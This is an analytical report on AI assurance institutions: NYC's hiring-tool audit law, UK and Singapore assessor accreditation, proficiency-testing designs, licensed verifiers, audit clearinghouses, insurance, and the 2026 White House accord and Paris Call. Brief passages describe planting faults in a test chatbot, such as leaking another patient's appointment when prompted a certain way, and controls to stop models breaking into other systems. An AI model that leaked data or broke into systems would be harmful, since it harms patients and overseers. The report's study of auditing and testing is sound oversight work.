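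When there is too little historical data, the auditor can use test data. About 16% of the reports did so, and in at least one the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will tend to show no bias even if the tool is biased. By contrast, Singapore's test of Savos ran synthetic CVs through the actual product.

Auditors even calculated the impact ratio differently. By definition, the most selected group has a ratio of 1 and no group can have a higher one, but 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law's short definition of the ratio was evidently not enough to ensure a consistent calculation.

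### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the report.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's helpline, never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Job applicants are also unlikely to complain unless they know that a tool rejected them and that the law covers it.

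DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that ignored the law entirely.

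DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that loses most complaints and examines only employers that have published audits is unlikely to find such evidence. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to check whether employers renew their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of tools, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

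Enforcement may since have become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive DCWP with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. But DCWP enforces many other consumer and worker laws, so hiring tools may get only a small part of the extra effort.

Local Law 144 has created work for auditors and made public some information that employers would otherwise have kept private, but nobody has shown that it reduced discrimination. To find out, researchers would need to know which employers use automated hiring tools and how their hiring changed after an audit. The law does not require employers to disclose either.

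### The two designs compared

| | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a system is covered | The provider, which must document and register an exemption from the list | The employer, which need not record or explain its decision |
| Who assesses | The provider for most listed uses; a notified body for many products and some biometric systems | An independent auditor |
| What the public can see | A database entry for most listed uses, with any notified body's certificate | A summary of selection or scoring rates and impact ratios |
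| Who enforces | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | DCWP |

New York City requires an outsider to audit hiring tools, while the EU lets providers assess their own. But the EU's rules cover much more than bias, and a provider may not sell a system that fails to meet them, whereas in New York a bad result only has to be published. The EU also puts the main duties on the company that built or commissioned the tool. New York puts the audit duty on employers, who mostly rent their tools, so an employer can be responsible for the audit of a system whose data and workings only the supplier can see. The penalties also differ. Breaches of the EU's high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

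Both laws let the regulated company decide first whether the law applies to it. The EU's approach leaves more evidence, because a provider that claims the exemption for low-risk systems must register, and an authority can ask for its reasons. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. A provider that decides its system isn't on the list at all still leaves no record, so the EU could have its own version of null compliance.

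New York makes more of the results public. A job seeker can read the selection rates of an audited tool, while a notified body's report on a biometric system normally stays private. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send audits to the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place and keep the old ones. That would make audits easier to find but would not explain why some are missing. To learn that, the city would also need a short declaration from every employer that uses a hiring tool, including an explanation from those that consider themselves outside the law.

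## Who checks that the assurers are competent?

New York City requires the auditor of a hiring tool to be independent but does not require any test of the auditor's skill. Auditors calculated the impact ratio in different ways, and an employer could not easily tell beforehand which of them would calculate it correctly. A hospital looking for someone to test its chatbot has the same difficulty.

In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT said the quality of what British assurers sell is unclear. Some organisations issued certificates of competence in AI assurance, but buyers could not easily judge these certificates, and UKAS had accredited none of the issuers. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

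### Certifying people, methods or firms

Suppose a small firm sends a tester to the hospital to run a bias test on the chatbot. An outside body could vouch for the tester, the test, or the firm. DSIT considered all three options.

A tester could earn a professional certificate by studying and passing an assessment, or an authority could register her after checking her existing skills and experience against a professional standard. Either would show clients that her firm employs qualified people and give newcomers a recognised way into the work. But both depend on courses and qualifications that mostly do not exist yet. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to understand risk, law, ethics, the client's sector and the wider effects of a system on society. Firms train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.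 The boundary between AI assurance and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work is also unclear.

Certifying a method, such as a procedure for bias audits, would make services more consistent, and buyers would know what to expect. A certificate based on an international standard could help British firms sell abroad. DSIT's main worry was cost and delay. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have stayed out because of the price. Assurers also combine methods differently for each client, and a firm with a certified method has a reason not to improve it. A certificate for a method, like one for a product, could also suggest that experts agree more than they do.

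Accrediting the firm would cover its competence, impartiality and consistency, and UKAS already runs a public directory of accredited certifiers. But an accreditor needs a standard to assess firms against, and DSIT found few that were suitable. AI assurers also offer such different services that one set of requirements would be hard to write. DSIT thought it more feasible in the near term for an accredited certifier to check an assurance firm's management system, meaning the procedures it uses to deliver a consistent service.

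DSIT began with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two options and demand for professional recognition was growing. BCS, the chartered professional body for computing, had already called for a register. The UK Cyber Security Council, which has set professional standards for a neighbouring field, also provided a model to copy. Even so, DSIT thought it was too early to create a regulator for the profession, and chose to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills needed.

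This order makes some sense, since knowledge of statistics and discrimination law goes out of date more slowly than methods for testing agents. But a qualification is little evidence of how well a particular job was done. A well-qualified tester whose firm gives her time to ask only 50 questions will probably miss a fault that affects one reply in a hundred.

### What Britain has done since

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, in June 2026 for an initial one-year term. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK runs an advisory group for industry.

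BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what the consortium should produce in its first year:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that assurers need
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it
- a list of the information that assurers need from clients for each kind of service
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' schemes
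- recommendations on how the profession should develop, including whether to certify or register its members

The list of information may be the most immediately useful of these. If a hospital knew in advance that an auditor would want the complaints log and the contractor's test results, it could require access to both in its contract with the contractor. The code of ethics is likely to have less effect at first. A professional body can usually punish a breach by removing someone from its register, but that matters only if clients insist on hiring registered people.

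The work could lead to a full certification scheme, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) names AI auditing, the most mature part of the market, as the likely place to start. BCS would have a financial interest in such a scheme, since professional bodies earn money from members and qualifications. Its experience of running registers is a good reason to involve it, but someone else should probably judge whether registration improves assurers' work. O'Sullivan's *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (2026) reports that in September BCS was still pressing the whole AI industry to professionalise.

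The roadmap also created an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of testing highly capable systems. The main award has gone to NPL for a Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL describes as a cornerstone of the fund. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records a four-year contract from April 2026, worth £10.5 million before VAT. DSIT awarded the contract without competition, saying that, for technical reasons, only NPL could do the work.

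If the whole contract comes out of the fund, about £0.5 million is left for everyone else, or nothing if the fund also has to cover the VAT. DSIT had planned to open a first round of applications in spring 2026, but no other award is known. The contract's targets are also undemanding. They require a minimum of about three each of research outputs, joint projects, events and training sessions, and none concerns whether assurers' tests become more accurate.

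Andy Burnham's government abolished DSIT in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but does not specify who takes over AI assurance. In September, ministers were still deciding where a few of DSIT's policy areas should go, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, who announced the consortium, is still the AI minister and now works across the prime minister's office and the business department.

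The projects seem to have survived. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active a week after the announcement. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) reports that NPL's new centre opened a call for evidence in September to help it decide which testing problems to tackle first. But the new government does not appear to have said publicly whether it has adopted the whole roadmap. NPL's contract runs until 2030, so the centre is fairly secure. The consortium's term ends around June 2027, when a minister will have to decide whether to extend it and whether to back a certification scheme.

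Others want the government to check firms as well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for British firms that assess AI in uses such as critical national infrastructure. UKAS would then certify the firms that met them, which would give public buyers a list of possible suppliers. The institute is a security research body, so ministers would first have to widen its remit. The proposal partly answers DSIT's objection that assurance services vary too much, because requirements are easier to write for one kind of work than for the whole market.

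### Singapore began with firms

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is open to companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, and not merely a testing product. The Foundation assesses five things:

- whether the firm can competently carry out the specific tests it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit
- whether it has a relevant track record and is committed to doing business in Singapore
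- whether its finances are sustainable
- whether it has the staff and systems to take on work
- whether the business it declares matches what it can actually do

Most of these criteria concern whether the firm is a dependable supplier, while the commitment to Singapore is industrial policy. Dependability matters to a hospital because a tester that went bankrupt could leave the work unfinished, but only the test of technical competence is directly relevant to whether the tester will find the chatbot's faults.

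Singapore avoids DSIT's two objections to accrediting firms by keeping its programme narrow. The programme covers technical testing of one kind of AI, and IMDA had already written a guide to that work. Each accreditation also applies to a documented scope, so accreditation to test for hallucination does not show that a firm can test a hiring tool for bias.

The Foundation charges no fee to apply or to be accredited. It accredited the first five firms on 14 October 2026, and each accreditation lasts 12 months. To renew, a firm must show that it is still competent and meets any new criteria. A year is short for a certification, but testing guidance can change within that time. IMDA published a separate kit for testing agents only nine months after its kit for other LLM applications.

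The AI Verify Foundation says that accrediting a firm does not guarantee that an application the firm has tested is safe. An assessment covers only the agreed risks at the time of the test. It does not cover risks that emerge later, differences between deployments, or problems in connecting to other companies' systems. The buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

The Foundation argues for testing whole applications because their parts can fail in combination, so excluding connections to other systems is awkward. If another company supplies the hospital's appointment system, an accredited tester's report might not cover whether the chatbot opens the wrong patient's record. The hospital should therefore name that connection in the test contract.

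The Foundation is also trying to grow the testing market. It runs the sandbox and offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers. An accreditor that wants more testers has a reason to admit weak firms, and removing one it had recommended would be embarrassing.

There is still a reasonable case for this arrangement. With only a handful of firms to accredit, a separate body would struggle to pay for itself. The Foundation has seen testers work on 30 applications, so it probably knows more about their methods than a new accreditor would. It also does not depend on fees from the firms it assesses, whereas UKAS charges the bodies it accredits and would lose income if they left. The Foundation has a reason to vet testers carefully, because a hospital would blame it for introducing an incompetent one. The conflict will matter more as the market grows. If the Foundation published how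 many firms it refuses or removes, outsiders could see whether it rejects any.

### How accreditors check the certifiers

There is an established system for checking certifiers of AI management systems. If the hospital's contractor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certifier has audited the contractor, and a national accreditor such as UKAS may have assessed the certifier. Accreditors from different countries also evaluate one another, so that a buyer in one country can rely on certificates from another.

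The accreditor works from two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every body that certifies management systems, whether for quality, information security or AI, and covers matters such as impartiality, competence and complaints. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI, including what the certifier's staff must know about the technology and how to calculate the length of an audit. Without rules on length, a certifier could undercut its rivals by sending one auditor for a day.

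An accreditor reads the certifier's procedures and records and watches its auditors at work with a real client. In September 2025, UKAS was carrying out these witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers, including BSI and Schellman, were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more had applied. UKAS also invited certifiers in this phase to help shape how it applies the general standard to AI. This is a practical way to start a scheme, but it gave the first certifiers some influence over the assessment.

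Accreditation is voluntary, so a firm without it can still sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A buyer should check that the certificate names the accreditor and that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman, for example, also audited Fieldguide for its AIUC-1 certificate, and accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 would not cover that work.

### Does anyone measure whether assurers find faults?

None of these schemes has published such a measure. An accreditor watching an audit can see whether the auditor samples enough records and asks sensible questions. But the accreditor does not know what is wrong at the client's organisation, so it cannot count the faults the auditor misses. Singapore's published criteria do not measure this either, since a firm can follow IMDA's guide and still overlook a serious fault.

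Laboratories that test blood, food and water have a way around this, called *proficiency testing*. An organiser prepares a sample whose contents it knows, sends portions to many laboratories and compares their answers with the right one. For measurements, the usual score is

z = (laboratory's result − correct value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

Suppose a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the allowed standard deviation is 1. A laboratory that reports 11 has a z-score of 1, which is fine. One that reports 13.5 has a z-score of 3.5. By convention, a laboratory that scores 3 or more in either direction has to find out what went wrong. The international standard for testing laboratories requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can, and accreditors check that they do.

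For AI, the organiser could build a copy of a hospital chatbot with fictional patients and plant faults in it. One leaflet might give the wrong advice on blood thinners, the filter might miss emergencies described in slang, and the chatbot might reveal another patient's appointment when asked in a certain way. Each firm would test the same version for the same number of hours and report what it found. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and its partners did something similar on a small scale when they planted faults in government websites for an AI agent to find, but they were testing the agent rather than an assurance firm.

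The organiser would need to know how often each fault appears, because a good tester can miss a rare one by chance. It could also score the rates that firms report, much as it would score reported levels of lead in water. If the organiser makes the chatbot give the wrong fasting time in 8% of replies about fasting, a firm that asks 400 independent questions on the topic should usually get within about three percentage points of that rate. A firm that reports 4% probably has a scoring problem, perhaps an LLM judge that accepts wrong times.

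A few faults would not be enough to rank firms. A firm that finds 16 of 20 faults has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 92%. Finding 80 of 100 narrows the interval to 71% to 87%. One chatbot could hardly contain 100 separate faults and still behave like a real product, so the organiser would need several applications or several rounds.

It would also have to count false alarms, since a firm could achieve a perfect catch rate by reporting everything as a fault. This is harder than with a water sample because the chatbot will have faults that nobody planted, so experts would have to check whether each unexpected finding was real. The real ones can help estimate how many faults remain. If a firm finds eight of ten planted faults and 12 unplanted ones, it has probably found about 80% of the unplanted ones too, which suggests a total of 15, with three still undiscovered. This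 assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as unplanted ones. If they are easier, as they may well be, more than three remain.

Firms could prepare specially for the exercise by assigning their best people or comparing findings with one another. American rules address both problems for medical laboratories, which must handle proficiency samples in the same way as patients' samples and may not discuss the results with one another before the deadline. An organiser of AI tests could go further and have a cooperating hospital hire the firm while posing as an ordinary client. The organiser would also need new faults for each round, because firms would remember the old ones.

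Process auditors would need a different exercise. The organiser could write the records of a fictional contractor and include problems such as a release that a manager approved before testing finished, or a run of unanswered complaints. People playing the staff would have to give consistent answers in interviews, so each round would take more effort than a technical test.

The time required of technical testers looks manageable. If each of Singapore's five accredited firms spent 100 hours on one round a year, the total would be 500 hours plus the organiser's own work. The Foundation could make taking part a condition of renewal. In Britain, NPL is an obvious candidate to run a scheme, because its contract for the new centre already includes helping industry to validate and verify assurance products and services. Firms might refuse to join if a poor first result would become public. Laboratory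 schemes usually identify participants only by a code number, so each can see how it compares with the rest without being named. That would help assurers to improve, but a hospital choosing between them would need to know which firm got which result.

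## What institutions have been proposed to deliver assurance?

Britain has started by trying to raise the skills of individual assurers, and Singapore by accrediting firms. Neither scheme requires suppliers to hire an assurer or act on the assurer's findings. Several proposals go further, and most of them concern the companies that develop the most capable AI models, though some could also cover an application like the hospital chatbot. The proposals differ on who approves the assurers, who pays them, who sees the results, and what happens when the results are bad.

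### Private verifiers with a state licence

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) would be a private body that a state licenses to check AI systems. The state would decide which risks matter. The IVO would write the detailed requirements, test systems against them, and withdraw its approval if a system later fell short. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that passed would get some legal protection if sued. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a precursor called "regulatory markets", in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, which compete for AI companies' business.

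California's SB 813, a bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organisations", certify AI systems. In the bill's 2025 form, the state's attorney general would examine each body's plan for reducing risk, and could approve the body for three years at a time or revoke its approval. An approved body could certify applications as well as models, and developers could use the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bodies would report to the attorney general and the legislature. The developers they certified would most likely have funded them.

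In 2025 the legislature passed SB 53 but not SB 813. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not make them hire an outside auditor. Interest in outside assessment has grown since then. By September 2026, state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry had all proposed schemes, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

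Supporters of IVOs argue that a private body can rewrite its tests within weeks each time the models change, which a legislature cannot do, and can pay specialists more than a state agency could. The legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer. Developers also learn in advance what counts as taking enough care, which a court would otherwise decide after someone was hurt.

Critics object mainly to the protection from claims. Suppose a supplier expects its chatbots to injure four patients a year, at a cost of $200,000 each in compensation. A better filter costs $250,000 a year and would prevent two of the injuries. Without protection, the supplier would buy the filter because it saves $400,000 in compensation. If a certificate defeats every claim, the filter saves the supplier nothing, and the supplier will buy it only if the IVO requires it. The injured patients also lose their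 compensation or have to seek it from the hospital.

So the scheme improves safety only if the IVO's requirements lead to at least as much care as the threat of being sued. That is doubtful for two reasons. IVOs that compete for clients can attract them by being lenient, and the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. An unreliable test does more damage when a court has to defer to it than when a buyer can ignore it.

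Supporters can reply that the state would revoke a lenient body's licence, but the state would first have to detect the leniency by comparing injuries across systems that different IVOs had certified. A weaker protection seems safer. The certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which an injured patient could overturn with evidence to the contrary.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

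Under most existing arrangements, the company under examination picks its examiner. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want to end this for AI developers in the United States. Their memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a federal clearinghouse with four functions:

- It would oversee AI auditing firms, with direct government involvement.
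- It would accredit them against minimum standards.
- It would collect fees from companies that opt in, and use the money to support auditors, including new firms.
- It would act as a neutral intermediary that decides which auditor does which audit.

Part of Garcia and Siegel Singh's argument is specific to American law. They expect two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, to erode the expertise and independence of federal agencies. They therefore doubt that an agency could do neutral technical testing itself, so they want Congress to give agencies a firm role in overseeing private auditors instead.

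Assignment is the most distinctive part of the plan. Suppose only one of five accredited firms is lenient enough to pass a certain product. A developer that knows which firm it is can choose it and pass. If the clearinghouse assigned firms at random, the developer would have a one in five chance of passing.

Random assignment would also show which firms are lenient. Say one firm passes 45 of its 50 clients and another passes 30 of 50. If the clients chose their auditors, the first firm may have attracted safer products. If a clearinghouse assigned clients at random, the two firms' clients should have about equally safe products on average, and a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. The clearinghouse could then investigate the first firm without knowing which products were safe.

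This comparison needs dozens of audits per firm, which would take years to collect for frontier models because only a few companies develop them. The method would suit hospital chatbots and hiring tools better because there are far more of them, but their assessors also have to know the sector. A clearinghouse could address this by drawing at random from the firms accredited for that kind of work.

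The opt-in fee looks like the plan's weak point. Developers that expect a bad result have the least reason to join, and a large member could threaten to leave and take its fees with it. The four recommendations cover how to choose, pay and supervise auditors, but not who should see an audit or what a developer must do after failing one. A government that adopted the plan would have to settle both, because even a neutral auditor achieves little if only the company that failed sees its report.

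### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that would show readers what kind of evidence an audit is based on. Two audits can reach the same conclusion even if one auditor read documents that the company selected and the other interviewed its staff and searched its records.

They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Their auditors would check the developer's claims about safety and security, and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audit would cover the whole company, including systems that it uses only internally. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

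| Level | What it means | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice. Auditors rely fairly heavily on what the company tells them and speak mainly about one system | Yes; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
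| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

A higher assurance level means that the reader can be more confident in the auditor's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company is unsafe.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with different tiers and specialities. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards.

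Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full reports, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The paper treats payment as an open problem and calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. After a bad result, pressure would come from others, such as insurers and public buyers, rather than from a fixed penalty. The paper recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence.

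The paper has more than 40 authors, and not all of them endorse every claim. They include staff of AIUC and of the product-testing company UL Solutions, both of which could gain from more demand for assurance.

### Which parts suit a deployed application

Much of this would be excessive for the hospital chatbot. Auditors of a frontier developer need to see how it trains its models, allocates its computing power and protects the models from theft. The hospital and its contractor rent their model, so they have none of this information. It also wouldn't make sense to spend heavily on ruling out an elaborate deception by the contractor, because the chatbot answers questions about parking and fasting.

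The idea behind the levels still applies, because a client can mislead an assurer without elaborate planning. Suppose the chatbot has had 10,000 conversations, and 100 of them contain dangerous advice. The assurer asks for examples, and the contractor sends 300 that it considers representative. If the contractor leaves out the dangerous ones, the assurer will find nothing wrong. If the assurer instead draws 300 at random from the complete log, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous conversation. In both cases the assurer could truthfully report that it "reviewed 300 real conversations", but the hospital could tell which review it had bought if the report also stated a level of assurance.

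Even the random sample relies on the log being complete. The assurer could avoid this assumption by recording conversations itself as they pass through the hospital's website, but that costs more and raises questions about patients' privacy. If the report states the assumption, the hospital can decide whether the extra confidence is worth it.

The paper's rules on expiry also apply here. Auditors would list the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse automatically if any condition failed. For the chatbot, auditors might limit their findings to a named model version and set of leaflets. They would occasionally review slow-moving matters such as governance in depth, carry out further reviews after major changes or incidents, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

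Like the AI Verify Foundation, Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole system from one part tested in isolation. An audit of the company that developed the hospital's model therefore could not replace a test of the chatbot, though it could save the hospital's assurer from having to ask some questions about the model's security and safeguards.

At least one new body, PACT AI, focuses on assurance for organisations that use AI in their products, services and operations, which the podcast *Scaling Laws* calls a neglected layer of AI governance (Slone, 2026). On the podcast, PACT AI's executive director, Bri Treece, and Slone, who works for UL Solutions, discussed what AI assurance could learn from other industries. PACT AI is too new to judge by results.

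### Delivery through insurance

UL Solutions grew out of a laboratory that American fire insurers backed in the 1890s. The insurers were paying for fires started by electric lighting and wanted to know which equipment was safe. An insurer of AI could similarly require an assessment before selling a policy, charge more for riskier applications, and refuse to cover the riskiest.

The hospital chatbot shows how a test result could feed into the price. In the earlier example it gave four dangerous replies in 500, or 0.8%, with a confidence interval from 0.3% to 2.0%. It answers 1,000 questions a week, or 52,000 a year. Suppose that one dangerous reply in 1,000 leads to a claim, and that the average claim costs £100,000. The expected cost of claims is

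52,000 × 0.008 × 0.001 × £100,000 = £41,600 a year

The estimate of claims is £15,600 at the low end of the interval and £104,000 at the high end. An insurer that knew only this test result would probably charge for some of the uncertainty, so the hospital's contractor could save money by paying for a larger test. If 2,000 questions produced 16 dangerous replies, the rate would still be 0.8%, but the interval would narrow to about 0.5% to 1.3%, and the upper estimate of claims would fall to about £68,000. Insurance can therefore give contractors a financial reason to test carefully, as well as to get good results.

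An insurer also has a better incentive than most assurers to assess accurately, because it pays the claims if it passes a dangerous application. An auditor paid by its client may lose nothing for the same mistake, at least until its reputation suffers. The incentive is weaker for an intermediary that designs the test and sells the policy but leaves other insurers to pay the claims.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered policies on the performance of AI systems since 2018. It examines the system and estimates how likely the system is to miss an agreed level of performance, and says it uses this estimate to set the terms. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses an AI tool, and the policy can pay out if the tool later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents alongside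 the standard that it now offers with the American accountants' institute.

This is reasonable evidence that insurers use assessments to decide whom to cover and on what terms. It is weaker evidence about price, because insurers rarely publish premiums alongside test scores. To measure how much a better score lowers the premium, an outsider would need quotes for similar applications with different scores. Other insurers would prefer to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to hold explicit cover.

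Insurance also has gaps that better testing would not close. Insurers care about harm that leads to claims. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool will usually never find out about the bias, so it may hardly affect the premium. An insurer also pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has little reason to worry about a disaster that costs a hundred times more. Finally, many applications share the same few models, so one update could introduce the same fault into 1,000 insured chatbots. The claims would then arrive together, whereas insurers normally rely on most of their customers not claiming at the same time.

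When assurance comes through insurance, the insurer sees the test results but the public usually does not. A hospital that asks a supplier for proof of insurance learns that an insurer was willing to cover the product, but it needs the exclusions and the limit to know how much risk the insurer accepted.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which sets out four layers of control:

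1. The company monitors its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company works with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
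4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and oversees the response.

In the third layer, the auditor assesses only whether the company's controls do what the company intended. If the company intended them to do little, they could pass easily. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation because it lets a contractor choose its own pass mark.

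Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and outside checks on quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but the clause itself shows the omissions.

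The accord is voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the accord itself says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

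The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board committee meeting by then.

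Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they will presumably use. A company could usefully ask its auditor to criticise the draft, but the auditor would then be assessing controls it had helped to shape. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline without having been audited.

The accord might eventually give a hospital some assurance about the model inside its chatbot. It would not cover whether the chatbot gives the right advice on blood thinners, because the controls concern attacks, weapons and models that break into other systems.

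### The Paris Call

France gathered a different group on 9 November 2026. The text of their declaration appears in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and, with a list of signatories, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine companies and nine governments signed it, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this declaration and the White House accord, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed only the accord.

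The Paris Call refers to outside testing twice, and the two passages differ in strength. In the first, the signatories jointly commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", which would be a substantial promise on its own.

Under the second passage, developers of frontier models will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that considers outside testing inappropriate for a model can decline it and still claim to have kept its word. The reference to existing practices also suggests that a company already working with some evaluators need not change anything.

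The commitment on publication is firmer. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them. They also agree to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing methods as well as results. The White House accord, in contrast, sends the auditor's reports to a committee of the company's own board. Under the publication commitment, however, the signatories decide which findings are sensitive, and a developer is likely to put its worst results in that category.

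The network of government institutes that ran the joint testing exercises is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call gives it a role in making methods comparable. This may be the network's most practical contribution to assurance more widely, because a method that removed the discrepancies it found between its own teams would also help firms that test chatbots.

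The text does not specify who decides whether an evaluator is qualified, who pays, or what happens if a signatory breaks its promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks teeth. That criticism is fair on outside testing, because the only firm wording binds the signatories only as a group.

### The schemes compared

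| Scheme | Who approves the assurers | Who pays | Who sees the results | What follows from a bad one | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers (SB 813, 2025 version) | The state attorney general | Probably the developers | The verifier and the developer; the state gets reports | No certificate, so no legal protection | Proposed |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in to a fee | Not among the four main recommendations | Not among the four main recommendations | Proposed |
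| Assurance levels (Brundage and colleagues) | An accreditation programme under an "auditor of auditors" | Open; the paper seeks alternatives to payment by the audited company | Boards and executives, sometimes regulators; a summary for the public | No fixed penalty; pressure from buyers and insurers | Proposed, though AAL-1 describes the best current practice |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insured company, through fees or premiums | The insurer and the insured company | A higher premium, exclusions or no cover | Operating |
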